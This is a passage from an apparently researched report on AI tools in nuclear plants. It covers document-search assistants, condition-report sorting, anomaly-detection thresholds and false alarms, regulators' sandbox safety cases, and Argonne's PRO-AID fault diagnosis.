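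If the same bearing had also failed in 2009, the only record might be a handwritten work order with an old equipment number. If a poor scan caused that work order to rank fortieth, the language model would never receive it, and its answer would describe two milder cases as if they were the only ones. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup that a worker who doesn't find something can "just fall back to the previous way they would search". That works when a search returns nothing, but an engineer who has been given two plausible cases has no reason to suspect a third.

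Similarity search can also return outdated revisions. Two versions of an alarm procedure may differ by a single number, which makes their vectors almost identical, so similarity can't establish which version is in force. The software has to filter by revision status, which works only if the plant has recorded that status correctly.

The model can also misread a correctly retrieved passage. The Crystal River procedure sets lower vibration thresholds for the turbine's bearings than for the pump's. If a summary applied the pump's thresholds to the turbine, a turbine reading of 4.5 mils would appear to need no action, even though it was well into the "danger" range.

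Nuclear Engineering International reports that every NIVA answer has inline citations that staff can check. An engineer who opens the cited procedure will probably catch the swapped thresholds, and would also catch an invented document. Citations help much less with an old revision, because it does contain the number, and not at all with the 2009 work order, because an answer can't cite a document that the model never received. They also help only if staff open them, which people may do less often after fifty correct answers in a row.

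According to the same article, field testing at Diablo Canyon proved the AI could work without dangerous errors, but the article gives no error rate. A useful test would be to count how many of the relevant records the tool retrieves for old investigations in which people eventually found them all. Neither PG&E nor the organisations behind NIVA seem to have published such a test.

### Sorting condition reports

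Workers at a nuclear plant write a condition report when they notice a defect or anything unusual. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *CAP Intelligent Advisor* puts the number at 10,000 or more a year for a typical US plant. The reports cover everything from cracked sidewalks to potentially unsafe conditions. A team from several disciplines screens the reports, and the plant's corrective action program tracks each problem until someone fixes it.

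The company Nuclearn sells software called CAP AI that assigns reports to categories and routes them to the right people. *Why We Invested in Nuclearn*, a post by SJF Ventures, one of the company's investors, says that CAP AI and a second Nuclearn tool automatically processed 87% of more than 38,000 reports. The post appears to be the earliest public source for this figure. It doesn't name the plant or the period, and no plant seems to have published a first-hand account.

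SJF Ventures also claims a saving of more than 5,600 engineering hours, or about ten minutes for each of the roughly 33,000 automated reports, so the figures are at least consistent with each other. But the 87% may not be typical. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk*, on the company's website, bases its savings estimate on automating only about 50% of screening.

SJF Ventures' other claim, "99.95% accuracy in regulatory-critical decision support", is harder to interpret. If it applies to all the automated reports, about 17 of them were wrong, which matters most if those reports described serious faults. If one report in 2,000 described a serious fault, a program that labelled every report as routine would be 99.95% accurate and would miss every serious fault. There is no reason to think Nuclearn's software behaves like that, but an overall accuracy figure can't rule it out. A more useful figure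 would be the share of serious reports that the software recognised as serious.

Test results also depend on who decides which answers were right. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* quotes an advocate of a similar system who claimed that "the machine outperformed the human every time". That could be true only if the testers scored both against a better standard than the original human decisions.

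Most misrouted reports probably cause a few days' delay and some irritation. In a worse case, a worker might report a small puddle of oil under a pump. The software classes the report as housekeeping, someone mops up the puddle, and the bearing keeps losing oil. On a feedwater pump, this could ruin the bearing and trip the reactor. On a standby safety pump, which the plant runs only for tests, the fault could stay hidden until the crew needs the pump. Until then, they would make decisions assuming it works.

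According to the same investor, Nuclearn's second tool helps with evaluations under the NRC's Maintenance Rule, which requires plants to monitor how well maintenance keeps important equipment working. If the tool wrongly discounts a failure, the plant may not notice that a component is failing too often.

People also misroute reports, especially when they have 40 a day to read. Nuclearn argues that backlogs are themselves a risk, which is fair, since a serious report can sit in one unread. Random checks of the automated decisions would be of limited help. At an error rate of 0.05%, a sample of 1,000 reports has about a 61% chance of containing no errors. It would be better for a person to read every report that mentions safety equipment, regardless of the software's confidence level.

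### The boundary the makers claim

Zawalick calls Neutron a "copilot", not a "decision-maker". Lauderdale told The Markup there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now". The IEEE Spectrum article likewise describes Nuclearn's models and NIVA as tools that "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

This seems accurate as a description of what the software can control, since nothing published suggests that any of these tools can move a valve or approve work on the plant. The claim seems less accurate for report sorting. When software screens a report and no person reviews the result, the software has made a decision that a committee used to make, even if most such decisions are trivial.

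The boundary also does less to prevent an assistant from influencing operators' decisions than from controlling equipment. Suppose the engineer who takes the operator's call about an "alert" on the feedwater pump asks an operating experience assistant about similar cases. The assistant finds three plants that ran for weeks with the same vibration until a planned outage, but misses a fourth where the bearing failed in two days. Based on that answer, the engineer tells the shift that the pump can keep running and suggests an interim action level of 3.2 mils.

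The crew receives a number with an engineer's name on it. They can still watch the vibration, and the "danger" alarm still works, so the error is survivable. But they can't know that the advice came from an incomplete search unless the engineer tells them how thorough it was. An engineer searching by hand could also miss the fourth plant, and might well miss more, but would know after an hour that the search had gone badly, which an engineer using the assistant may not.

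Vendors themselves advertise this kind of influence. Oxford (2025), in *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations*, repeats a claim that Nuclearn's language model solved a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant. These pumps supply cooling water when the main supply fails. If the claim is true, the model has already affected equipment that operators rely on after a reactor trip.

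NIVA's planned troubleshooting assistant would go further. In March 2026, Austin described its purpose as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions" and scheduled it for the second quarter. It was still in development at the August launch, and World Nuclear News reported that a pilot was planned for later in 2026. As of October, there appears to be no public announcement that the pilot has started.

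Nuclear Engineering International expects the assistant to suggest possible failure points and take plant staff through a problem step by step, with citations they can check before touching any equipment. It would draw on documents, unlike tools such as Argonne's PRO-AID, in which a language model explains faults found in live plant data. Citations are less useful for verifying a diagnosis than a search result. For example, a cited report can establish that a worn bearing caused a pump to vibrate in 2009, but an engineer still has to test the pump to find out whether a worn bearing is causing the vibration today.

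### Is the paperwork part of the safety?

The sharpest criticism of generative AI in the nuclear industry comes from Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. The institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* describes both as proponents of nuclear power and quotes Guerra as saying "it's safe because we make it safe".

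*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) mainly criticizes the use of language models to draft licensing documents. It argues that vendors treat these documents as the product of licensing, when the purpose is for the people responsible for a plant to understand and control its risks. Engineers who write a safety case, the structured argument that a plant is acceptably safe, have to work out what could go wrong and compare ways of preventing it. If a model writes the safety case, the people responsible for the plant may not gain that understanding.

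Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that review can make up for this. A model can produce convincing text with subtle errors and omissions, and automation bias makes these harder for even an expert to catch. Checking the draft properly might take longer than writing it. They cite a NASA literature review that found no studies of how automating these arguments affects the people who supervise the work. They also criticize a Microsoft proposal in which a user asks a model to describe an image in a plant's renewal application, saying that anyone who needed to ask would be unqualified to work on the application.

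Some of their evidence is weaker. They cite a 2024 test in which leading models correctly answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions, but newer models have since replaced those, and the test measured what models could recall without looking anything up. They also cite a finding that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19%, but it concerned early-2025 tools and a different kind of work. The argument about understanding doesn't depend on either result and would still apply to a model that rarely made mistakes.

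The industry's reply is mostly about its workforce. In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, Lauderdale said he saw no way for nuclear power to expand as planned without generative AI to increase what its workers can do. Jordan Tyman, who directs the AI project at Diablo Canyon, wants engineers to spend less time on administration and more on technical problems. Vendors add that their tools cite sources and that a qualified person reviews every draft. These replies address the complaint about wasted labour better than the one about understanding, since a reviewer can approve an argument without being able to reconstruct it.

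The industry has the stronger case on document search. Spending weeks finding out which database holds a valve's records doesn't help an engineer understand the valve, and an engineer who already has the full history has more time to think about it. Guerra and Khlaaf are more persuasive about the drafting of safety arguments. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* fits that distinction fairly well, because it proposes a federal ban on AI in permitting, not on document search at operating plants.

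The two uses overlap. Guerra and Khlaaf note that licensing continues throughout a plant's life, and Tyman hopes the Diablo Canyon tool will help with licence amendments. Guerra and Khlaaf's warning about convincing text with omissions applies as much to the engineer on the night call as to a licensing reviewer. The engineer may have minutes, while the reviewer usually has months and a regulator reads the result. But the engineer's question is narrower, and the crew's instruments will show if the pump gets worse.

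The tools' uses are also growing. Tamara Kneese, of the research group Data & Society, told The Markup that AI could help with document retrieval but that she didn't trust it to "stop there". The state's independent safety committee for Diablo Canyon raised no safety concerns, but it visited in December 2024 and January 2025, when users could search only public regulatory data. Tyman has since said that one possible next use is developing procedures. Operators follow those procedures when an alarm sounds, so a drafting error that got past review would become part of their instructions.

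## Real-time anomaly detection and the regulators' mock safety case

Anomaly detection software continuously reads live plant data and flags measurements that differ from what a model predicts for a healthy plant. Unlike a document assistant, which responds only when someone asks a question, it can prompt staff to inspect a pump that nobody was worried about. It is also closer to the control loop, because staff decide what to do while the pump is still running.

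In 2025, regulators, plant owners and AI developers used RegLab, a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), to work through what it would take to justify such a tool. *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025) describes RegLab as a sandbox where these groups explore how regulation would apply to a hypothetical but realistic use of new technology. Taking part is not a shortcut through a regulator's normal review, and the regulators don't endorse the technology.

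Britain tried the idea first, in a trial by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency. ONR's *End of project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023) describes the trial, which looked at a robot working inside a glovebox and at AI that would support or challenge claims about structural integrity. According to *Operations Engineer*, the trial drew on the civil aviation regulator's experience with sandboxes.

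RegLab's first full cycle brought about 30 people to Toronto in October 2025. OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes the case they examined as an AI that monitors real-time data from many sensors and looks for behaviour outside "expected operational norms". The AI was meant to detect faults early, manage risk as plant conditions change, schedule maintenance according to risk, and justify running closer to operating limits. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that participants developed a mock case covering safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards (the controls that keep nuclear material out of weapons), then went through it over two workshops. Nobody ran a detector on a plant, so the exercise is evidence about what regulators would ask for but can't establish how well the software works.

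### How a detector decides that something is unusual

Consider the feedwater pump again, and the bearing on the turbine that drives it. Engineers first choose several months of data from a time when they believe the pump was healthy. From these data, the software learns how the signals move together, such as how vibration changes with speed, flow and oil temperature. A typical detector then repeats the same steps every minute:

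1. It reads all the signals.
2. It predicts each signal from the others. At the present speed and flow, it might expect a vibration of 1.6 mils.
3. It subtracts the prediction from the measurement. If the sensor reads 2.1 mils, the difference, called the residual, is 0.5.
4. It compares the residual with a threshold, often a multiple of the residual's usual scatter. If the standard deviation is 0.1 mil, this residual is five standard deviations from zero, and the software flags it.

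The detector gives an earlier warning than the fixed "alert" alarm at Crystal River, which would not have sounded until vibration reached 2.4 mils. The detector allows for the pump's speed and flow, so it can respond to lower vibration than a fixed alarm, which must be set above the highest level that is normal under any conditions.

Kim and Zhang (2025) note that engineers often choose anomaly detection when training data are limited or imbalanced, as they are in nuclear plants. A plant has years of readings from healthy pumps and very few from failing ones. Software trained to recognise particular faults would need many examples of each fault, while an anomaly detector needs only the healthy data.

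The disadvantage is that a flag shows only that something is unusual. The bearing may be wearing out, the sensor may be failing, or the crew may have lined up the pumps in a way that the model's training data didn't include. Separate diagnostic tools, such as Argonne's PRO-AID, try to find the cause.

### Fourteen false alarms a day

Suppose the software checks 1,000 signals every minute, and a healthy signal triggers a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. Even at that low rate, the software would produce about 14 false alarms a day, because it makes 1.44 million checks. A false alarm rate of 1% per check, which might seem acceptable in a research paper, would produce 14,400 a day.

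If the plant develops one real fault a week, staff will see about 100 false alarms for each real alarm. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, one false alarm per 100,000 checks corresponds to a threshold of about 4.4 standard deviations. Raising the threshold to 5.3 would cut false alarms to about one a week for the whole plant.

The higher threshold also misses more faults. If a valve sticks briefly and shifts a signal by five standard deviations for a single check, the lower threshold catches it 72% of the time and the higher one only 37%.

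The software has many chances to detect a lasting fault, so here the higher threshold mostly delays detection. If wear raises the vibration by a tenth of a standard deviation each day, the flag comes about nine days later. That delay hardly matters for a bearing that wears out over six months, but it could take up all the warning time for one that fails within two weeks.

Engineers can improve on this simple trade-off, for example by having the software wait for two high residuals in a row. The original threshold would then produce one false alarm in about 19 years if the errors were independent, but in a real plant they aren't. When operators reduce power for a weekend, the model may face conditions it wasn't trained on, and dozens of signals can move away from their predictions together and stay there. The number of false alarms then depends on how often the plant enters new conditions,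 which nobody can calculate from the scatter in the training data.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers a later British exercise on other uses of AI, but it deals with the same choice between false alarms and missed faults, which engineers call the operating point. ONR wants people to consider this balance when they write a system's requirements. That seems right, because if staff adjust the threshold later, when they are tired of false alarms, the system will probably come to miss more faults.

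### Who receives the flag

A company with several reactors can send their data to one remote monitoring centre, where specialists look at every flag. Ten reactors with 14 false alarms a day each would produce about 140 a day. At five minutes per alarm, checking them would take roughly 12 hours of work, which a small team can manage. The analysts discard most of the flags and call the plant about the rest. This spares the plant's staff many false alarms, but when an analyst dismisses a real fault, the crew never learns about the flag.

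The flags could instead go to a system engineer at the plant, who knows the pump and can send someone to take a separate reading with a portable instrument. But the engineer has other work and may not look at a flag from Saturday night until Monday.

Fourteen false alarms a day is about seven per 12-hour shift. If operators followed the normal alarm routine for each one, somebody would have to write a procedure for an alarm that indicates only that something is unusual. At ten minutes each, the false alarms would take more than an hour of every shift. They might also cluster during a power change, when the crew is busiest.

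Crews may also misjudge how far to trust the flags. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a set of principles from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and its British and US counterparts, ONR and NRC, points out that operators trust their instruments because these behave predictably and because a second channel usually reveals a bad reading. Operators can even memorise the logic circuits. If they can't see how an AI works, they may second-guess everything, or trust it too completely to serve as a backup.

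RegLab's participants also worried that people could lose skills. An engineer who has waited for the software's flags for ten years may have stopped reading the trend plots that would reveal a fault it missed. ONR considers this loss of skill particularly important where people make the final decision or have to take over when the AI is unavailable.

### What a one-way link prevents

Plants can stop monitoring software from acting on equipment by sending data to the software through a one-way link. One common form is an optical fibre with a light source at the plant end and only a light detector at the other. The receiving end can't send a signal back, so even faulty or hacked software can't open a valve through that link. The hardware provides this protection, so it doesn't depend on anyone understanding how the AI works.

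Two of the principles that CNSC, ONR and NRC set out follow the same reasoning. One is to isolate the AI from the systems around it, and the other is to limit its inputs and outputs with conventional equipment, so that engineers can trust the whole arrangement instead of the AI component.

A one-way link does not stop bad advice from reaching the shift, because an analyst can still pass it on by telephone. The link is also harder to use when the flags go to the control room, because they then have to come back into the plant, even if only to a separate screen with no connection to the controls.

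The safety case therefore depends on who receives the system's flags. If they go to a monitoring centre, the owner mainly has to show that the link is one-way and that the existing alarms and inspections continue unchanged. If they go to the control room, the owner also has to show that the crew can interpret a flag during a disturbance and won't neglect something more urgent. The three regulators use a decision aid for reactor operators as an example of a system with no standard of its own. They would expect the owner to start from existing standards for control rooms and safety software, identify where these don't fit the AI, and find other ways to manage the remaining risk.

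### Consequence and time to check

CNSC, ONR and NRC sort AI systems by two questions, how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy the AI has. They describe autonomy largely in terms of time. As an AI moves from giving advice towards running things, people have less opportunity to notice a mistake and correct it. The combinations put different demands on the owner:

| | People can check the output before acting on it | People have little time to check |
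|---|---|---|
| **Failure would have little or no effect on safety** | The owner may have more flexibility in using the AI. | The owner has to maintain the AI and control changes to it, because people may not be able to step in. |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | The owner needs a robust way to verify every output, because a hidden error could do harm later. Tools that help maintain safety systems may belong here. | The AI has to work properly, or more robust systems have to limit the damage when it fails. AI-optimised control and protection may belong here. |

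This is close to Bye's view that time to check matters more than the type of algorithm. The regulators also consider consequence separately, which helps with cases that his boundary doesn't settle. A detector that monitors a standby safety pump is offline analytics if an engineer reviews its flags each week. But if the plant tests the pump less because the detector has flagged nothing, a missed fault could stay hidden until an accident, since the engineer would have plenty of time to check but no flag to prompt it.

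Even an AI use in the least demanding box of the table can affect safety. The regulators give the example of an AI that analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends dropping some of the work. The turbine isn't a safety system, but if the missing maintenance leads to more turbine trips, those cause more reactor trips, and the plant calls on its safety systems more often than it should. This matters for RegLab's third aim, scheduling maintenance according to risk, because a cancelled inspection can't find problems the detector missed.

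The regulators say that the scheme doesn't quantify the risk. They write that no method exists to calculate the failure probability of an AI component, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give much assurance. Engineers normally justify safety equipment partly by estimating how often it will fail. Without such an estimate, they have to rely on the safeguards around the AI.

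### Explanations, data and barriers

Explainability is how far a person can see the reasons for a tool's output. For the pump, the software could display the expected vibration beside the measured vibration, with the speed and flow readings it used. An engineer who saw an impossible flow reading would suspect the flow meter before the bearing. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says that AI systems must be able to "show their working" with quantified, auditable reasons. But the participants concluded that explainability alone is not enough where a failure would have serious safety consequences.

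There are good reasons to agree with them. An explanation comes with a flag, so operators get none when the software misses a fault. An accurate explanation can also accompany a wrong answer. If the bearing was already worn when engineers collected the training data, the software will correctly explain that today's vibration matches the pattern it learned as healthy. Explanations also come too late for the part of the safety case in which engineers work out how a system could fail. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, argues that this analysis is very difficult for AI because its reasoning is opaque and developers usually don't fully specify its behaviour.

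The worn bearing is a data problem, and the RegLab participants treated data as the other major challenge. They wanted representative, well-governed data and stressed that having a lot of it isn't enough. Nuclear News lists some of their suggestions, including independent verification of the data, records that auditors can trace, and tight boundaries that stop an AI from operating outside the conditions it was trained on.

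With such boundaries, a detector trained at between 85% and 100% power would have to switch itself off when the crew reduced power to 63%, as the Fermi 2 crew did because of a vibrating pump. The crew would lose the tool just when the plant was in an unusual state and they were most interested in that pump. Switching off is still better than producing results outside the training range, provided that the display clearly shows that the detector is off. If the screen only shows no flags, operators may assume that nothing is wrong.

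Developers could instead let the software keep learning as conditions change. Adelard sees the appeal of this where the data change slowly, but points out that the owner would have to show that every possible change in the software's behaviour was safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases. In anomaly detection, there is also the risk that if a bearing wears slowly enough, the software will learn to treat the wear as normal. A detector that stops learning before it goes into service avoids this, but may flag healthy readings as soon as the plant installs a new pump.

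Participants also discussed barriers around the AI, such as hybrid designs in which fixed rules or a physical model of the equipment corroborate the AI's output, or in which the AI only supplements a conventional analysis. The pump's "danger" alarm is a simple barrier because it works regardless of what the detector does. However, if the alarm and the detector depend on the same vibration sensor and it reads low, both will miss the fault. An alarm on bearing temperature would be more independent of the detector.

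Live data could be useful to regulators as well as operators, but the participants worried that giving regulators access might shift legal responsibility. If an inspector had seen the flag on Tuesday and the pump failed on Friday, the owner could ask why the inspector had said nothing. On a similar question about suppliers, ONR is firm that a plant remains legally accountable even if it delegates some of the oversight of an AI to them.

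### Twenty-nine faults

ONR published the results of its second sandbox in May 2026. The sandbox examined an AI that screens X-ray images of welds for defects and a group of tools for measuring and sorting radioactive waste, but not live monitoring. All of these systems learn from examples that people have labelled and stop learning before they go into service, and each does a single task. ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing British regulation, though it says this isn't a formal regulatory position.

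The exercise is useful here mainly because it shows what evidence a detector would need. The participants built their mock cases on three claims: the requirements are defined well enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. For the welds, the requirement was clear: the AI should have at least a 90% chance of detecting a serious defect, with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard.

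Suppose a regulator asked the same of the pump detector. The simplest way to meet the standard would be to test the detector on 29 real faults and have it catch them all, since a detector that caught only 90% of faults would have less than a 5% chance of doing so (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). If it missed one, the test would need more faults. A single plant is very unlikely to have records of 29 bearing failures on its feedwater pumps. Weld defects are scarce too, and ONR suggests considering data from other applications or synthetic data. But engineers can simulate only the faults that someone has thought of, and anomaly detection is appealing largely because it might catch faults that no one has thought of.

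Anomaly flags are also harder to verify. A radiographer can look at the film and decide whether the AI was right about a weld, but to find out whether a flag on a pump was false, someone may have to open the pump or wait to see whether a fault develops.

The third claim needs attention for as long as the detector is in use. ONR warns that both planned changes, such as maintenance, and unplanned shifts in the data can invalidate earlier evidence. For a detector on 1,000 signals, a single refuelling outage might bring dozens of changes. Retesting everything after each one would be impractical, so the owner needs a way to decide which changes require retesting.

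Results from operating plants would help more than another mock case, but few seem to be public. ONR writes that examples of AI in operational use are limited, particularly for supporting safety-related functions. No nuclear plant appears to have published a complete record of how many flags its monitoring software raised, how many corresponded to real faults, and which faults it missed. A company's account of a failure its software caught early can be true but omit false alarms and missed faults.

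A plant could collect this record without much risk. ONR suggests gathering evidence during trials or an early period of operation, under strict controls that the operator relaxes only as the evidence improves. For a monitoring tool, the plant could keep all its inspections and alarms in place for a full fuel cycle, log every flag the tool raises, and compare the log with every fault found in other ways.

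### Running closer to the limits

The last of RegLab's four aims was to "justify plant actions that enable operations closer to the limits and conditions of operation". The real-time AI would then be part of the reason for allowing the plant to run with less margin. Blue Wave's fuel forecasts are different because an independent online measurement reveals a bad prediction.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that some quantity has an operating limit of 100 and a fault can make it drift upwards by 1 an hour. Operators check it every four hours, so if the plant runs at 95, the highest value they can find is 99. If a detector reliably catches the drift within an hour, the plant could run at 98 and still never exceed 99. But if the detector misses the drift, the quantity passes the limit after two hours and can reach 102 by the next check.

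At 95, a missed fault leaves the plant no worse off than it would be without the detector, but at 98 the plant depends on it. The software and its error rate are the same, but a failure at 98 has greater consequences and leaves people less time to notice it. The owner's intended use has therefore moved the detector towards the most demanding box in the regulators' scheme.

According to Nuclear News, the participants "doubled down on the need for diverse and redundant barriers" when they considered this aim. A conventional alarm at 99 would be one such barrier. But if that alarm is reliable enough to protect the limit, the alarm, not the AI, justifies running at 98, and the plant could have installed it without any AI. If no conventional barrier can protect the limit, perhaps because no instrument measures the quantity directly, the safety case depends on a detector whose failure probability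 nobody can calculate.

A detector doesn't have to be perfect to be a useful barrier, because engineers routinely combine several imperfect layers. One that catches nine drifts out of ten would be useful, but the owner would have to prove that rate and prove that the detector and the alarm won't fail together. ONR reports that research it commissioned has found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. It leaves some room for the layered argument, though, because it says it now sees indications that a suitable design of the whole system may make an adequate safety case possible in some applications.

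Until someone produces that case, it is easier to defend keeping the plant at 95 and using the detector to give the crew a few extra hours of warning. The plant then gets more safety from the tool, but probably not the extra output that would pay for it.

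## Diagnostic advice for operators: Argonne's PRO-AID

Unlike an anomaly detector, diagnostic software is meant to identify the cause of a problem, such as a leak, a blocked valve or a bad sensor, while the plant is running. If the diagnosis appears on a screen in the main control room, the software is an advisory system inside Bye's control loop.

PRO-AID (Parameter-Free Reasoning Operator for Automated Identification and Diagnosis), from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, is one of the better documented examples. It combines the physics of pipes, pumps and heat exchangers with logical rules, rather than relying on patterns learned from past faults. The approach goes back to PRODIAG, a system that Reifman and Wei (1999) proposed for identifying faulty components early in a disturbance. According to the abstract of *Prodiag*, engineers could move the system to another plant by changing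 only the files that described the plant's layout. Argonne says the current software builds its model automatically from a plant's piping diagram and a library of standard components.

### Three sensors and six faults

Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, describe how PRO-AID reaches a diagnosis. Mass, momentum and energy are conserved in every component, so the sensor readings around healthy equipment must satisfy certain equations. The software subtracts one side of each equation from the other, and the difference, or residual, should be zero. If it isn't, something that appears in that equation is faulty.

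Here is a made-up example. A pump draws water from an open tank and pushes it through a short pipe and a valve into another open tank. One flow meter and a pressure sensor sit just after the pump, and a second flow meter sits after the valve. With flow in kilograms per second and pressure in bar, the healthy equipment obeys three equations:

- Pump: pressure = 5 − (first flow ÷ 100)²
- Valve: second flow = 50 × √pressure
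- Pipe: first flow = second flow

When everything works, the sensors read 100, 4.0 and 100 (first flow, pressure, second flow), and all three residuals are zero.

Now suppose they read 100, 4.0 and 90. The pump equation still holds, but the valve equation fails because 4 bar should push 100 through the valve. The pipe equation fails too. The second flow meter is the only item that appears in both failed equations and not in the one that holds, so it is probably wrong.

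Suppose instead that the readings are 107.7, 3.84 and 98.0. The flow meters again disagree by about 10, but this time the pump and valve equations both hold. Only the pipe equation fails, so water is escaping between the meters.

Each single fault has its own pattern:

| Fault | Pump residual | Valve residual | Pipe residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flow meter wrong | Not zero | Zero | Not zero |
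| Second flow meter wrong | Zero | Not zero | Not zero |
| Pressure sensor wrong | Not zero | Not zero | Zero |
| Worn pump | Not zero | Zero | Zero |
| Blocked valve | Zero | Not zero | Zero |
| Leak | Zero | Zero | Not zero |

Readings are noisy, so PRO-AID uses a statistical test to decide whether a residual really differs from zero. It then ranks the possible faults by probability.

The method depends heavily on having enough sensors. Without the first flow meter, a leak and a worn pump look the same, because both make the pressure too low for the flow that the remaining meter measures. PRO-AID can fill some gaps with virtual sensors, which are values it calculates from other readings, but these values are less reliable when those readings or the equipment behind them are faulty.

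Two simultaneous faults can also produce the same readings as a different single fault. The readings 100, 4.0 and 90 would appear if the pipe were leaking 10 kilograms per second and a partly blocked valve were passing only 90. A bad meter is much more likely, so software would be right to rank it first, but occasionally it would attribute a real leak to a bad meter. *Computerized operator support system phase II development*, which describes an earlier control room prototype, left simultaneous faults to future versions.

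### Putting the diagnosis into words

PRO-AID outputs fault codes and lists of residuals. Dave and colleagues added GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to explain this output in plain English and answer questions.

GPT-4 had no information about the plant, and the version used could take in only about 12 pages of text at a time. A program called a symbolic engine therefore sits between GPT-4 and PRO-AID. The engine stores a graph of which sensors, components and faults are connected to each residual. When a user asks a question, the engine gives GPT-4 the relevant connections, PRO-AID's current diagnosis and summaries of the sensor data, and GPT-4 describes the fault that PRO-AID has diagnosed.

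Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* quotes a press release claiming that the engine "acts to eliminate hallucinations", which is too strong. A model given the right facts is less likely to invent others, but it can still misstate the ones it has, just as a document assistant can misread a correctly retrieved procedure. To support the claim, somebody would have to ask the system many questions and count the wrong answers.

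### One biased thermometer

Dave and colleagues tested the system at the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop, an Argonne facility that circulates liquid sodium, a coolant for some advanced reactors. The facility's operators added a false 10 °C to the signal from one thermocouple (an electrical thermometer) at the outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five residuals moved away from zero. Their pattern matched the correct fault among the nine on the system's list.

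That was the only fault tested in the paper. The experiment didn't include a leak, a failed component or two simultaneous faults, and it doesn't establish how often PRO-AID raises false alarms. The only operators the paper mentions are those who injected the fault, and nobody tested whether an operator would understand PRO-AID's explanation or make a better decision because of it.

The paper prints four of GPT-4's answers but doesn't score them. GPT-4 identified the faulty thermocouple and correctly explained why the other faults didn't fit. It was less convincing about a healthy thermocouple nearby, writing that the readings were "becoming less consistent over time" and then concluding that the sensor was operating normally. The conclusion was correct, but an operator could not have reached it from the reasons given. A newer model might do better, although there seems to be no published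 test with enough questions to find out.

Argonne says it has also tried PRO-AID on data from two US nuclear utilities, and that the software diagnosed faulty sensors and other anomalies. Argonne doesn't say how many faults there were or how many the software missed.

### Faults missing from the training data

A fault classifier trained only on data needs labelled examples. For the pump and valve, engineers might give it thousands of sets of readings labelled "healthy", "worn pump" or "bad meter". If none came from a leak, the classifier would still have to give a leak one of those three labels, and might do so with high confidence. PRO-AID needs no examples of leaks, because the pipe equation fails whenever water is lost.

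Nuclear classifiers are likely to have such gaps because there are so few recorded failures to train them on. In *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants*, a review for Sweden's nuclear regulator, Håkansson and Blackett (2025) write that most earlier applications were tailored to specific scenarios. *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder* (2022), which uses a data-trained method, cites work by Yang and Kim on recognising accidents that were absent from training. A classifier that can label an event "unknown" is safer than one that can't, but that label gives the crew little more information than an anomaly detector would.

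The physical method can also miss faults. Despite the name "parameter-free", engineers or software must fit some values in the component models to plant data. Argonne advertises that PRO-AID recalibrates these values during operation, so it could come to treat slow wear as normal, as a detector that keeps learning could. PRO-AID also detects a fault only if the fault disturbs one of its equations. A worn bearing on a feedwater pump may change the pump's vibration long before it noticeably changes pressure, flow or motor power, so a data-trained detector would probably find it sooner.

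Vilim (2022), in *Process-Constrained Data Analytics for Sensor Assignment and Calibration*, compares the two approaches on several criteria, including whether the developer can state formally which faults the tool can and can't diagnose. The equation-based approach has an advantage on this criterion because engineers can work out a table like the one above before they install anything. But Vilim leads the PRO-AID work, and his comparison is a checklist. There appears to be no public test of both methods on the same unfamiliar faults.

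### Eighteen seconds and 26 minutes

Idaho National Laboratory has tried PRO-AID with licensed operators as part of a computerised operator support system, an advisory system that combines fault detection with displays and on-screen procedures. In *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*, Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2017) tested prototypes with three crews in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a plant's control room. According to Menser's *Staying Ahead of the Curve* (2024), the operators came from the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. Only the third crew, which had three members, worked with live PRO-AID diagnoses.

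In one scenario, a small leak started in the letdown line, which draws water out of the reactor's cooling system for cleaning. PRO-AID detected it within 18 seconds, while the ordinary alarms took 26 minutes, but the plant had too few sensors there for the software to locate the leak exactly, or even to determine whether the line had broken or become blocked. In another scenario, a seal on a reactor coolant pump leaked too slowly to set off any alarm. PRO-AID detected it within seconds, and the operators confirmed the diagnosis in under two minutes.

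The alarms would sound at 26 minutes, but an attentive operator might notice the falling letdown flow before then. Ulrich and colleagues had too few crews for meaningful statistics, so they relied mainly on interviews and observation. The operators liked the early warnings but worried that highlighting a component on the screen might draw their attention to the wrong place.

The researchers tried a second design on the turbine controls, using a few prepared scenarios instead of a full diagnostic model. When the system diagnosed a sensor as faulty, it replaced the reading with an estimate and displayed a message. This keeps operators from seeing a misleading reading, but if the diagnosis is wrong, it also removes the reading they could have used to catch the error.

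### Too many alarms

A single fault can push hundreds of quantities past their alarm setpoints. Alarm filtering is meant to hide or group the alarms that follow from that fault. If a pump trips, for instance, a low-flow alarm downstream adds little information. Engineers can write filtering rules by hand, or an AI filter might learn which alarms usually occur together.

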